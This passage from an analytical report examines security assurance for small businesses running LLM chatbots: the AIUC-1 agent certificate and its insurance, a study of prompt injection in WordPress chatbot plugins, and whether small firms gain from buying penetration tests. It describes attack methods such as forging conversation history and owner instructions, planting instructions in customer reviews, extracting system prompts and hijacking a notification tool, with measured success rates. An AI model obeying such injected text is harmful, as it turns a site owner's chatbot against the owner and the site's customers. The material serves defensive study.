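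A software audit would also be harder to recheck than a test of chimney emissions, which a second inspector can repeat with the same instrument and compare with a legal limit. A SOC 2 auditor tests controls that the vendor has selected, often by looking at records from months earlier. A second auditor could repeat that work if the first one kept the evidence, but could not easily tell whether the vendor had left out an important control. If the audit included attacks on a chatbot, the second auditor would need the same version of the model and enough attempts to tell whether the first tester was careless or unlucky.

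Rechecking audits need not be prohibitively expensive. If each audit cost $10,000 and a second firm fully repeated one in five, the rechecks would add an average of $2,000 per vendor. The fixed fee would still have to cover careful work, and the second firm would need access to confidential records.

The larger obstacle is that nobody has the regulator's role. Gujarat's plants had to submit their audits to an authority that could penalise or close them. SOC 2 is voluntary and its reports go to customers, so a vendor that disliked its assigned auditor could offer them an ISO certificate or a penetration test report instead. A group of large buyers could create some of the same pressure by agreeing to accept only reports from a shared pool, funded by all the vendors, that assigns auditors at random. Banks that use the same suppliers might have enough purchasing power to do this, but the kettle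 shop would benefit only if its chatbot vendor also sold to a bank.

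## AIUC-1: a certificate for AI agents with insurance attached

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents that appeared in 2025. It requires testers to attack the vendor's agent, whereas a vendor can get a clean SOC 2 report without such testing. Vendors can also get insurance with the certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up in California, writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance.

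### The company and its standard

Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang founded AIUC, whose legal name is Caliber Labs. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, led by Nat Friedman's fund NFDG. Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* values the company at $57.43 million after that investment, which implies that the investors received about 26% of the company. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that AIUC has now raised $40 million, but does not make clear whether this includes the first $15 million.

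One of AIUC's founders was Anthropic's first product hire, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann is an investor. AIUC could therefore have a conflict of interest if it tests products that run on models from Anthropic or its rivals. This matters less than OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo, because AIUC certifies whole products and does not rank models.

The standard has 51 requirements, according to Stan (2026), in *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s*. They fall into six areas:

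| Area | What it covers | What could go wrong at the kettle shop |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, unauthorised actions, weak access controls | A product review makes the chatbot issue a refund |
| Data and privacy | Leaks of personal data, use of customers' data for training | The chatbot shows one customer another's order |
| Reliability | Invented answers, unsafe tool calls | The chatbot invents a 90-day refund period |
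| Safety | Harmful or off-topic output, human review | The chatbot gives a customer medical advice |
| Accountability | Incident plans, logs, checks on suppliers | Nobody knows who should switch the chatbot off |
| Society | Help with cyberattacks or with weapons of mass destruction | The chatbot helps a stranger write malware |

Red teaming cannot test all 51 requirements, since attacking a chatbot would not show whether its vendor has a sensible incident plan. Stan therefore cannot be right that each one needs a written policy, a technical implementation, an operating process and quarterly red teaming by outsiders. The security executive Lenny Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that a vendor can meet some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone.

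AIUC-1 is a "standard" only on AIUC's own authority. AIUC also accredits the auditors for AIUC-1, whereas outside bodies supervise the auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2. MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and the law firm Orrick helped develop the standard, and a consortium of security leaders from large companies comments on it. The consortium grew from more than 60 members in February 2026 to more than 250 in August. Some members work for companies that hold the certificate or may want it.

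### From scope to certificate

Suppose a company sells a customer service agent to hundreds of shops and wants the certificate. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a certified vendor in that business, describes the process in roughly this order:

1. The vendor defines which product is under review, sets up an environment for the tests and lists the available evidence. This usually exposes the first gaps.
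2. An accredited audit firm collects policies, contracts and technical records. The vendor repairs the gaps, for example by writing a missing incident plan.
3. AIUC tests the agent for invented answers, unsafe tool calls and weakness to attacks such as prompt injection. The vendor then deals with the flaws.
4. The audit firm completes its report, and AIUC issues the certificate and a badge for the vendor's website.
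5. The certificate lasts 12 months, but only if the agent goes through technical tests again at least every three months.

AIUC's estimates of how long this takes range from four to ten weeks. Fin's guide does not give a price, and neither do the auditors Schellman and BSI in describing their part of the work.

The retests limit how long a change to the underlying model can go untested. If a change comes at a random point between two AIUC tests, customers use the changed agent for six or seven weeks, on average, before AIUC tests it, which is far better than waiting up to a year. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so two certified vendors may have met different versions of it.

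Announcements can give buyers the wrong idea of who attacked the agent during testing. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to accounting firms, wrote that Schellman "conducted" its certification. But according to Schellman (2026), AIUC performs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence, writes detailed reports and offers "certification guidance". BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* likewise limits BSI's role to an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

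### 900 tests or 5,000

AIUC has certified companies in several industries, and their announcements tend to say they were the first of their kind to be certified. Fieldguide was the first in audit software, KPMG was the first Big Four accounting firm, and BlackLine calls itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate, according to Bramwell (2026) in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*. These companies sell mainly to other businesses, whose purchasing departments ask about security.

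The announcements also tend to give the number of tests. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, reportedly went through more than 5,000 simulations. Agent Insured, a website about insurance for AI agents, gives the same figure for AIUC's audits in general, so it may describe the usual process rather than a count for ElevenLabs. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 tests of a platform it built. AI Era's *AIUC-1* cites more than 2,000 for UiPath, which sells office automation, and PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* reports thousands for the coding assistant Cursor.

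| Company | What AIUC certified | Reported testing |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Voice agents | More than 5,000 simulations |
| UiPath | Automation for large companies | More than 2,000 risk scenarios |
| Cursor | Coding agents | Thousands of evaluations in a dozen risk categories |
| KPMG | aIQ Capture, an "organizational intelligence" platform | More than 900 tests, including hallucinations, high-risk subjects, content safety and prompt injection |
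| Lovable | A platform that writes software from plain-language instructions | Quarterly red teaming; the requirements include safe defaults for generated code and isolation of running code |

The simulation counts in the table are not enough to compare how thoroughly AIUC examined ElevenLabs and KPMG. A "simulation" could be one message or a conversation of 20, and 5,000 simulations could be 5,000 different attacks or 500 attacks that AIUC tried ten times each. A voice agent that takes calls from the public also needs different tests from a platform that KPMG's own staff supervise.

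The announcements give the amount of testing AIUC did but not the results. KPMG names the certified product without saying which version AIUC tested, which model the product ran on or how many tests it failed. No failure rate seems to be public for ElevenLabs or Lovable either.

### What a customer can infer

Even a perfect score would leave some doubt. KPMG lists four kinds of test and "other scenarios". If AIUC had divided 900 tests equally among those five groups, 180 would have been prompt injections. An agent vulnerable to 1% of injections would have a 16% chance of resisting all 180 (0.99¹⁸⁰), assuming that the attempts were independent. With 1,000 injections, a fifth of ElevenLabs's reported total, that chance would fall to about 0.004%. More tests are therefore useful if the vendor also publishes the results and the attacks differ from one another.

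Repairs between test rounds make the second round's results harder to interpret. Suppose 45 of 900 attacks work, the vendor adds a filter that recognises those 45, and AIUC then repeats the same 900. The failure rate drops from 5% to zero, although a criminal who rewords one of the attacks might still get through. A low rate is much stronger evidence of security if AIUC writes new attacks for the second round. Fin's guide says that vendors mitigate the flaws AIUC finds, but it doesn't say whether the second round uses new attacks or what failure rate counts as a pass.

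Buyers can conclude from a certificate that someone outside the vendor attacked the agent to test it, and that the vendor had to respond to what AIUC found. To keep the certificate, the vendor must undergo more tests within three months. The vendor has probably also written down who is responsible when the agent fails.

Business customers can learn more by asking for the audit report, which contains the evaluation results. Zeltser advises them to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent" and lets the vendor choose what to certify. Zeltser also recommends asking for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

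If the kettle shop built its chatbot with Lovable, the certificate would cover Lovable's coding agent but presumably not the chatbot. If the shop rented a certified customer service agent, AIUC would have attacked that agent in the vendor's test environment, before the shop added its own refund rules, product pages and order database. The vendor's general defences against prompt injection would still help, but AIUC would not have noticed that the shop's lookup tool can edit orders.

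### What the insurance covers

AIUC's policy for ElevenLabs covers financial losses from hallucinations (false statements by the model) and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). If a voice agent invents a discount that the company has to honour, that loss would seem to qualify. A hijacked agent that issues false refunds fits neither category. Stan describes the cover attached to Lovable's certificate more broadly, as insurance against the failures that the standard is meant to prevent, which would include a hijacking. AIUC doesn't appear to publish the policies, which would settle whether hijackings are covered.

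Accounts also differ on who can claim. Insurance Journal (2025) describes liability cover for AI vendors and their customers. Stan mentions only customers who use a certified agent. In InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, ElevenLabs co-founder Mati Staniszewski speaks of insurance that "our partners" need. If the policy covers the vendor's liability, a customer with a loss must first establish that the vendor owes it money, whereas a customer with its own rights under the policy can claim directly from the insurer.

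Some certified companies may have no insurance policy. KPMG's announcement does not mention buying insurance for its platform, and Fin lists only the certificate, the report and the badge as what a certified company receives. Stan's remark that certification and liability "arrive together" may therefore be true of Lovable but not of every certified company.

Other companies carry at least part of the risk. TBPN Digest refers to "traditional insurers" without naming them, and Stan names Lloyd's of London. Lloyd's is a marketplace where separate groups of investors, called syndicates, accept risks, so a customer cannot tell from its name alone which syndicate would pay or how much of each loss AIUC would bear.

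The limits of AIUC's policies don't seem to be public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts AI insurance cover in general at $9 million to $50 million a policy. Neely writes that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. Policies in Parekh's range would cover 4.5% to 25% of such a loss.

No claim on an AIUC policy seems to be public. Even if there have been no claims, that is weak evidence of good testing, because AIUC announced its first policy only in February 2026. If 50 insured agents each had a 1% chance of a claim per year, the chance of a year with no claims would be 61%. If careless testing doubled each agent's chance to 2%, the chance of a year with no claims would still be 36%.

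### The AICPA's offering and the auditors

On 19 October 2026, the AICPA announced a joint offering with AIUC. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. Bramwell reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

The two parts complement each other, since SOC 2 covers the vendor's general controls and AIUC's tests cover the agent's behaviour. The AICPA's peer reviewers provide some outside supervision, but only of accountants' audits. Unless the offering extends their role to AIUC's tests, nobody from the accounting profession would check whether AIUC's attacks were any good.

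At least three firms now audit against AIUC-1. Schellman became the first in February 2026. BSI, an international certification body, offers the operational audit, and the accounting firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation. To deliver the combined package, BSI would presumably need a partner that can sign SOC 2 reports.

Schellman's involvement is notable because one of its directors, Terry O'Brien, was among the critics of cheap SOC 2 reports. A vendor can still choose the most accommodating of the AIUC-1 auditors, and Zeltser expects the pressures that weakened SOC 2 to affect how closely they read evidence. AIUC runs the technical tests whichever auditor the vendor picks, so competition between auditors should not weaken the tests, but any leniency at AIUC would affect every certificate.

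### Four roles in one company

Zeltser considers AIUC's combination of roles the certificate's most serious structural problem, and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates conflicts of interest at every step. If the standard is strict, fewer vendors will qualify. If the tests find too many flaws, certification takes longer and vendors may give up. Each certificate AIUC issues can also lead to an insurance sale.

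Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them, and this contributed to inflated ratings. TBPN Digest says AIUC modelled its standard on SOC 2 and on Moody's, one of those agencies.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money when certified agents failed. The rating agencies, by contrast, did not have to compensate investors when a highly rated bond defaulted. Insurance Journal reports that safer systems get better terms, so the premium might also distinguish an excellent agent from one that barely qualified. At present, though, customers who see the badge cannot see the premium.

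There are also good practical reasons to combine the roles. An insurer needs to know how often agents fail, and a tester who sees the claims can learn which attacks cause real losses and add them to the next round of tests. A separate insurer, tester and standards body would have to agree to share confidential data. Why You Should Join, a favourable profile of AIUC, points out that security rules for card data helped online payments grow. But the card networks behind those rules could require shops to follow them, whereas a vendor that dislikes AIUC's terms can choose another certificate or none.

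### When AIUC would lose money

The founders' reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC keeps. Suppose AIUC earns $30,000 a year, after costs, from certifying and insuring a vendor whose agent it has doubts about. That agent is more likely than a sound one to cause a loss that uses up the whole policy. Turning the vendor away makes financial sense only if AIUC's share of the extra expected claims exceeds $30,000 a year. The figures in this table are invented, except for two of the limits, which come from Parekh's range.

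| Extra chance of a full claim per year | Policy limit | Extra expected claims per year | Share of losses at which AIUC should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $50 million | $1,000,000 | Above 3% |
| 2% | $9 million | $180,000 | Above 17% |
| 0.5% | $9 million | $45,000 | Above 67% |
| 0.5% | $1 million | $5,000 | Refusing never pays |

If AIUC kept 10% of each loss, it would refuse the vendor in the first case and accept it in the other three. Its reply is therefore stronger for larger policies and for agents more likely to cause expensive accidents.

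AIUC's size limits how much of the insured risk it can keep. It has raised perhaps $40 million, so a single $50 million claim could bankrupt it if it carried the whole risk. Even a 10% share of that claim would cost it $5 million, an eighth of the money it has raised, so a small share could worry AIUC's managers more than the averages in the table suggest. But AIUC may keep no share at all, since companies that arrange insurance on behalf of others often earn a commission and leave the losses to the insurers.

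In that case, the insurers would have to discipline AIUC. They could demand better tests, raise prices or stop backing its certificates, and AIUC would then lose a large part of its business. This is a serious threat to a young company, but it would take time to have any effect. Trout (2026) writes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that AI-related losses are growing and that major insurers have begun to take notice. Trout is now a research fellow at AIUC but did this research before joining. Even attentive insurers would struggle to judge AIUC's work from insurance claims, because a small group of badly tested agents would often get through a year without any.

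Insurers can also protect themselves without making agents safer. An insurer whose policy excludes prompt injection pays nothing when an attacker uses it to hijack an agent, so the insurer has no financial reason to test for it. Nor does an insurer have a financial reason to prevent losses above the policy limit or harm to people who have no claim. In the earlier example of a leak that costs the shop $5,000 and its customers $50,000, a policy that covers only the shop's loss would give AIUC a reason to prevent one-eleventh of the damage.

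The reply is therefore plausible, but AIUC has not given outsiders the figures they need to check it. AIUC could publish the share of losses it keeps, its usual limits and exclusions, and the number of claims each year without revealing anything about individual customers. The insurers could also pay an independent firm to repeat a random sample of AIUC's tests, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. Repeating the tests would be easier than rechecking a SOC 2 audit if AIUC saved its attacks and the vendor kept a copy of the version AIUC tested. It would also reveal weak tests years before the claims did.

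## Chatbot plugins on 10,000 websites: what small deployers run

Many small websites get their chatbot from a plugin, an add-on that connects the site to a commercial model. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 of these plugins for weaknesses to prompt injection and counted the sites that used them. US government bodies and IBM funded the study, and the researchers work at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Unlike Cobalt's records, the study includes deployers that never bought a security test.

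### Between the website and the model

Seven of the plugins work only on WordPress. To use one, the site owner opens an account with an AI developer such as OpenAI, enters the account's key in the plugin and pays for each use of the model. When a visitor asks a question, the website's own server sends it to the model. The other ten are commercial products that work on any site. They send a visitor's question to the plugin company's server, which forwards it to the model. The owner pays the plugin company a regular fee and changes the chatbot's settings in a dashboard.

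To choose the WordPress plugins, Kaya and colleagues searched the plugin directory for ChatGPT chatbots and got 116 results. The plugins they dropped included those with fewer than 50 installations, those they could not get running and those that could not use the site's own data. They found the ten commercial products through search engines and comparison articles.

Kaya and colleagues did not test larger customer service platforms such as Zendesk, Tidio and Intercom, which they consider less prone to the same problems. The study's results therefore do not apply to a small shop that pays for Intercom.

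### How many of the chatbots work

Each plugin leaves a recognisable marker in a web page's code. Kaya and colleagues searched for these markers in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found them on 10,417 of 38.3 million sites. The April 2025 edition had 17,474 such sites, an increase of 68%, or 56% excluding two plugins that have no August count. No newer count seems to be public. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, a November 2026 paper, still cites the figure of more than 10,000.

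A site can have the marker without having a working chatbot. In September 2024, Kaya and colleagues visited 200 randomly chosen sites from the list. Of these, 195 were online, 180 still had the marker, 162 showed a chatbot and 125 had one that answered. If the whole list was similar, it contained about 6,500 working chatbots.

Most of the failures were on sites where the owner managed the account with the AI developer. On those sites, 39 of 69 visible chatbots worked (57%), compared with 86 of 93 (92%) where a plugin company managed it. Thirteen of the failed chatbots had used up their OpenAI quota, and two relied on a model that was no longer available. Owners who don't notice that their chatbot has stopped working will probably miss security updates too.

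The list does not give staff numbers, and some of the sites belong to universities, local governments and international airports. But only 7.5% of the sites on the list were among the million most popular.

### A conversation history that visitors can change

A model does not store a conversation, so the software resends the earlier messages with each new question. It labels each message with a role: "system" for the owner's instructions, "assistant" for the chatbot's replies and "user" for what the visitor types. Training a model to prioritize system messages protects the owner only if visitors cannot write them.

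Eight plugins accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking whether it had changed. A visitor could therefore insert replies that the chatbot had never given and, in seven of the eight, instructions that seemed to come from the owner. None of the eight showed the forged messages in the owner's dashboard. About 8,000 of the sites used these plugins, though perhaps only 5,000 of those had a working chatbot.

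Kaya and colleagues tested 300 live chatbots that used the most popular plugin. When they simply asked for the system prompt, 1% of the chatbots revealed it. When they used a forged system message, 56% did.

They then built their own chatbot, a sales agent for water bottles, and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They tried to make it reveal its system prompt, write code, and use a notification tool to send the company's staff a link of the attacker's choosing. The site owner pays for the model, so a stranger who gets the chatbot to write code is using it at the owner's expense.

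They repeated each attack with three system prompts. The basic one resembled a template that 36% of the live chatbots with known prompts used. The strict one, based on a template that 33% used, also forbade tasks outside the chatbot's role. The third added an explicit ban on coding. The table gives the average success rate over ten attempts per model. The last column covers only OpenAI's models, because the others do not accept extra system messages.

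| Attack | System prompt | Ordinary message | Forged chatbot reply | Forged owner instruction (OpenAI only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Basic | 28% | 41% | 54% |
| | Strict | 0% | 38% | 60% |
| | Strict, coding banned | 1% | 42% | 60% |
| Write code | Basic | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| | Strict | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| | Strict, coding banned | 0% | 15% | 24% |
| Misuse the notification tool | Basic | 37% | 48% | 30% |
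| | Strict | 38% | 67% | 40% |
| | Strict, coding banned | 37% | 71% | 60% |

Stricter prompts worked well when visitors could only type ordinary messages and were trying to get code or the system prompt. They also made it harder to get code with forged messages, though the strictest prompt still failed in 24% of attempts that used a forged owner instruction. They did not protect the notification tool, and forged messages targeting it succeeded more often with the stricter prompts than with the basic one.

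For the tool, the model mattered more than the prompt. Ordinary messages succeeded every time on Google's models, in about a third of attempts on Anthropic's, and almost never on OpenAI's. This is also why the last column can be lower than the others in those rows.

Kaya and colleagues put the advantage of forging messages at three- to eightfold. In their table, a forged reply was about six times as likely as an ordinary message to make the chatbot write code under the basic prompt, but less than twice as likely to make it misuse the tool. No ratio can be calculated where ordinary messages never worked.

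The percentages are rough. An attack that failed in all ten trials could have a true success rate of up to about 26%. Kaya and colleagues also used the best of only five wordings for each attack, so a determined attacker might do better. The newest models tested, such as GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have since been superseded. A chatbot on a current model may resist these attacks better, but the broken chatbots in the spot check suggest some owners rarely change their settings.

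### Customer reviews among the owner's instructions

Fifteen of the 17 plugins can copy text from the website so the owner does not have to type it in. They copy all the visible text on a page, including what strangers wrote there, such as customer reviews. Seven plugins then label this text as a system message, which gives it the same authority as the owner's instructions.

A planted review keeps affecting the chatbot until someone deletes the copied text. The owner would struggle to find that text because the dashboards of 13 of the 15 plugins do not show what the chatbot retrieved.

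To see how many shops were exposed, Kaya and colleagues randomly chose 100 online shops with working chatbots from the most popular plugin. Customers could post reviews or comments on 41 of the sites, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked the chatbots on those 36 sites about particular reviews, and 13 gave details that could only have come from the reviews.

Because the sample was only 100 shops, the true share of exposed shops could be from about 8% to 21%. The 13% figure applies only to shops with that plugin, although the study's abstract gives it for e-commerce websites in general. The study may also have missed some exposed shops, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss individual customers.

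Kaya and colleagues tested the attack on their own site, not on real ones, by posting a comment that told the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand of bottle and show the results. When the software added the page's text to the owner's instructions, the attack succeeded in 41% of attempts with the basic prompt and 35% with the strict one. When the software labelled the text as the output of a tool, which models are trained to give the lowest priority, the rates were 13% and 6%. The label, which the plugin maker chooses, therefore made more difference than the prompt.

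The possible damage depends on what the chatbot can do. About 7,600 sites used the most popular plugin in April 2025, and Kaya and colleagues found that 144 of those sites' chatbots, or about 2%, had tools switched on. The plugin had added tools only two months earlier, so the share has probably grown. Web search and appointment booking were the most common ready-made tools, and 42 chatbots had custom tools, such as order tracking. The kettle shop's chatbot, which can issue refunds, would be among the few riskier ones.

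### What the plugin makers did

Kaya and colleagues told the makers of all eight plugins about the history flaw in October 2024. Four replied within three days. The maker of the most widely used plugin ran a bug bounty, and by December it had moved the conversation history to its own servers. It also added stricter prompt templates that forbid coding, probably because users had reported real abuse.

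The maker of the second most popular plugin left the flaw in place because some features rely on changing messages, but the plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forgery. The other six makers either did not respond or had not fixed the flaw by the time of the study. By April 2025 counts, about 13,300 sites used the eight plugins. Only one plugin, used by 7,600 of those sites, was fully fixed, so about 5,700 sites were using plugins that still had the flaw.

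The fix is not technically difficult. A plugin can keep the history on a server, or attach a digital signature to each message to detect changes. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) reports that, in tests, integrity checks on stored conversations caught all 126 alterations for each model, with no false alarms.

The makers of the two most popular plugins also heard about the risk posed by reviews, but neither had acted on it. Kaya and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to find the parts of a page where strangers can write, so that a plugin can leave them out. On 30 pages from ten shops, it found the right parts and made one false identification. It cost about $0.05 a page, or about $10 for a shop with 200 product pages. They also had a language model add rules against hijacking to the chatbots' instructions, which cut the success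 of attacks by 40% to 75%. The conference reviewers who accepted the study noted that nobody had established how well these defences work against attackers who adapt to them.

A simpler flaw in one plugin sent the site owner's OpenAI key to every visitor's browser, where anyone could copy it and run up the owner's bill. More than 130 sites used that plugin, and its maker only partly fixed the flaw, even after a second warning.

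### Newer evidence on attacks and models

Kaya and colleagues measured how many sites an attacker could reach, but not how many had suffered losses. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for injections already on the web. They searched 1.2 billion URLs from October 2025 for known phrases, checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections. Site operators had placed most of them, often to keep AI crawlers away. Only 220 (1.8%) were in comments and other user posts, across 81 sites.

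That is very few, though the search would have missed injections with unusual wording, most of those in other languages and anything behind a login. The number may be rising. Khodayari and colleagues cite Google (2026), which scanned public web pages and found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. According to SecurityWeek, Google's scan also found harmless pranks and attempts to influence search results.

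Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, asking each to summarise the page. Closed-source models followed the injections in five of 800 trials. Across all the models, injections worked most often in plain text (3.9%), the form that chatbot plugins usually extract. These rates are far below the 41% in Kaya and colleagues' experiment, but most of the injections were not written for the model that read them, whereas Kaya and colleagues' comment named the chatbot's search tool and gave it a specific task.

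*Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models treat altered conversations by inserting false facts in five ways. GPT-5.4 Mini accepted none of them in 500 conversations. Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite accepted them in 37.9% of its later replies, and GLM-4.5-Air in 23.2%. The Gemini model accepted 0.1% of false facts that appeared as its own earlier statements, but 94% when an instruction posing as a system-level order told it to treat them as true. If the same holds for hijacked tasks, which the study did not test, forged owner instructions would remain the more serious half of the history flaw.

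Stricter prompts also have limits outside website plugins. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) tested LLM applications on several commercial hosting platforms. More than 80% of those tested on each platform leaked their system prompt, and about 52% of the developers whose applications leaked had included instructions meant to prevent leaks.

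### Who controlled each flaw

A site owner can reduce most of these risks but can remove few of them at the source.

| Flaw | Who can repair it | What the site owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors can change the conversation history | Plugin maker | Switch plugins, or turn off tools |
| Reviews mixed with the owner's text | Plugin maker | Supply product details by hand instead of copying whole pages |
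| Weak system prompt | Site owner, usually starting from the maker's template | Forbid unrelated tasks by name |
| Tools that are easy to hijack | Plugin maker for the standard instructions, site owner for custom tools | Turn off tools the chatbot does not need |
| A model that obeys injected text | AI developer | Choose another model, if the plugin offers one |
| Exhausted quota or outdated plugin | Site owner | Check the account and install updates |

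The owner is nominally responsible for the system prompt, but plugin makers strongly influence it. Kaya and colleagues extracted the prompts of 219 live chatbots and found that 76% closely followed a known template and 31% were exact copies. Better templates would therefore help many owners who never edit their prompts, although changing a template may not change prompts that owners have already copied from it.

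A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, but the owner of a WordPress site usually has to install a plugin's fix. Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in AI Engine* (2025) describes a critical flaw in a plugin that lets AI agents manage a website. A researcher reported it through Wordfence's bounty program and earned $2,145. The developer released a fix five days after receiving the details. Sites that had turned on an optional setting remained at risk until their owners installed the update and replaced an access token that strangers might already have copied.

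Outside testers sometimes examine a shared plugin without a site owner hiring them. Robinson reports in *Taking over AI chatbots* that the security firm Prism Infosec chose two WordPress chatbot plugins to examine, one with about 70,000 active installations and the other with just over 30. It found four conventional web flaws, such as SQL injection, which the developers have since repaired.

That kind of scrutiny can miss flaws specific to chatbots. Two of the WordPress plugins in Kaya and colleagues' study each had more than ten publicly recorded conventional flaws, yet the unprotected conversation history went unnoticed for nearly two years. A tester hired by the kettle shop might have found it by changing a message on its way to the server. The shop could then have reported the flaw to the plugin's maker, but could not have repaired the software.

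## Whether a small deployer has reason to buy a test

Any of the thousands of sites with the conversation-history flaw could have hired a tester to look for it. Official surveys suggest that few small firms hire testers for any of their software, and for most small firms, not hiring one makes financial sense.

### How many firms test

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's latest annual survey, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), found that 13% of businesses had carried out a penetration test in the previous 12 months. The report does not split that figure by business size. However, 52% of all businesses took at least one step to identify cyber risks, such as a risk assessment or a mock phishing email, compared with 81% of medium businesses and 91% of large ones.

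Spain's statistics institute, INE, does publish testing rates by size. The table puts them beside some of DSIT's figures for the UK.

| | 1–9 staff | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests its IT security (Spain) | No figure | 30% | 52% | 81% |
| Reviews the security risks of its direct suppliers (UK) | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Has an outside security provider (UK) | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
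| Has a separate cyber insurance policy (UK) | 8% | 15% | 24% | 32% |
| Has heard of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate (UK) | 14% | 25% | 56% | 64% |

The Spanish rates probably overstate how many firms have someone try to break into their software. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, counted both penetration tests and checks that backups work as security tests in its 2019 survey. If INE used the same definition, the 30% would include any firm that had only checked its backups.

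In Britain, DSIT found that 18% of businesses had carried out a vulnerability audit, and about two-thirds of those used outsiders for some or all of it. But the most common item in these audits was whether the company had a security strategy, which an auditor can establish without examining the software.

None of these figures is specific to LLM applications. DSIT asked about AI for the first time in this edition and found that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering it. Of those, 24% had security practices for managing the risks, which is about 7% of all businesses. The question covers staff who use AI tools at work as well as chatbots for customers, and a written rule against pasting in customer data would count as a practice. The share of small deployers that have had their chatbot tested is unknown but probably well below 13%.

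### What a test is worth to one firm

Suppose, for illustration, that a test costs $15,000 and a small deployer has a 3% chance each year of a serious incident involving its chatbot. The incident would cost the firm $200,000 and other people, mostly its customers, $300,000. Testing the chatbot and fixing what the testers find would remove 40% of the risk.

The yearly benefit of a test is the chance of an incident, times the share of that risk the test removes, times the loss. For the firm, that is 0.03 × 0.40 × $200,000, or $2,400. For the firm and its customers together, it is 0.03 × 0.40 × $500,000, or $6,000. The test costs more than either amount, so the firm is right not to buy it, and a government that cared equally about the firm and its customers would not want it to.

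The 40% figure is fairly generous. Cobalt's customers had fixed 38.4% of the serious flaws found in their LLM applications, so a firm that fixed flaws at that rate would need testers who found nearly all of them.

The next table changes one figure at a time.

| What changes | Yearly benefit to the firm | Yearly benefit to everyone | Worth it for the firm? | Worth it overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
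| Nothing | $2,400 | $6,000 | No | No |
| The chance of an incident is 10% | $8,000 | $20,000 | No | Yes |
| The chance of an incident is 20% | $16,000 | $40,000 | Yes | Yes |
| The firm would lose $1.5 million | $18,000 | $21,600 | Yes | Yes |
| Other people would lose $1.5 million | $2,400 | $20,400 | No | Yes |
| Testing and fixing removes all the risk | $6,000 | $15,000 | No | Breaks even |
| The test costs $3,500 | $2,400 | $6,000 | No | Yes |
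| The test costs $2,000 | $2,400 | $6,000 | Yes | Yes |

With the other figures unchanged, the test is worth buying for the firm if the chance of an incident is above 18.75%, its own loss would exceed $1.25 million, or the price is below $2,400. When customers' losses are also counted, the test is worth buying if the chance is above 7.5%, the total loss would exceed $1.25 million, or the price is below $6,000. If only a threshold in the second set is met, a self-interested firm will skip a test whose total benefit exceeds its price. In the starting case, making the firm pay for its customers' losses would not change its decision, because even the full $6,000 benefit is less than the price.

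A test would also be worth more if its benefits lasted. The firm would recover the $15,000 after a little over six years, or two and a half if the benefits to everyone are counted. But the AI developer will probably have replaced the model several times in six years, and the plugin will have changed too.

The survey data suggest that the starting figures overstate the risk for a typical small firm. INE reports that 14.1% of firms with 10 to 49 staff had an IT security incident, and that 7.6% of those incidents led to the disclosure of confidential data through intrusion, phishing or a malicious employee. That is about 1.1% of firms, presumably over a year, across all their systems. A 3% chance from the chatbot alone would be nearly three times as high.

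The losses are usually small as well. DSIT asked businesses what their most disruptive breach or attack had cost, and the median answer was £0. Among businesses with fewer than 50 staff, 95% of answers were about £4,000 or less. If an incident cost the firm £4,000, the test would be worth £48 a year to it.

These answers leave out what customers lost, and DSIT warns that a survey of this size does not capture rare, very expensive cases well. Those cases matter more to a small firm than averages suggest, because a $200,000 loss might close it. A cautious owner could reasonably pay more than $2,400 to avoid the risk, but insurance would usually do this more cheaply than a test that leaves 60% of the risk in place.

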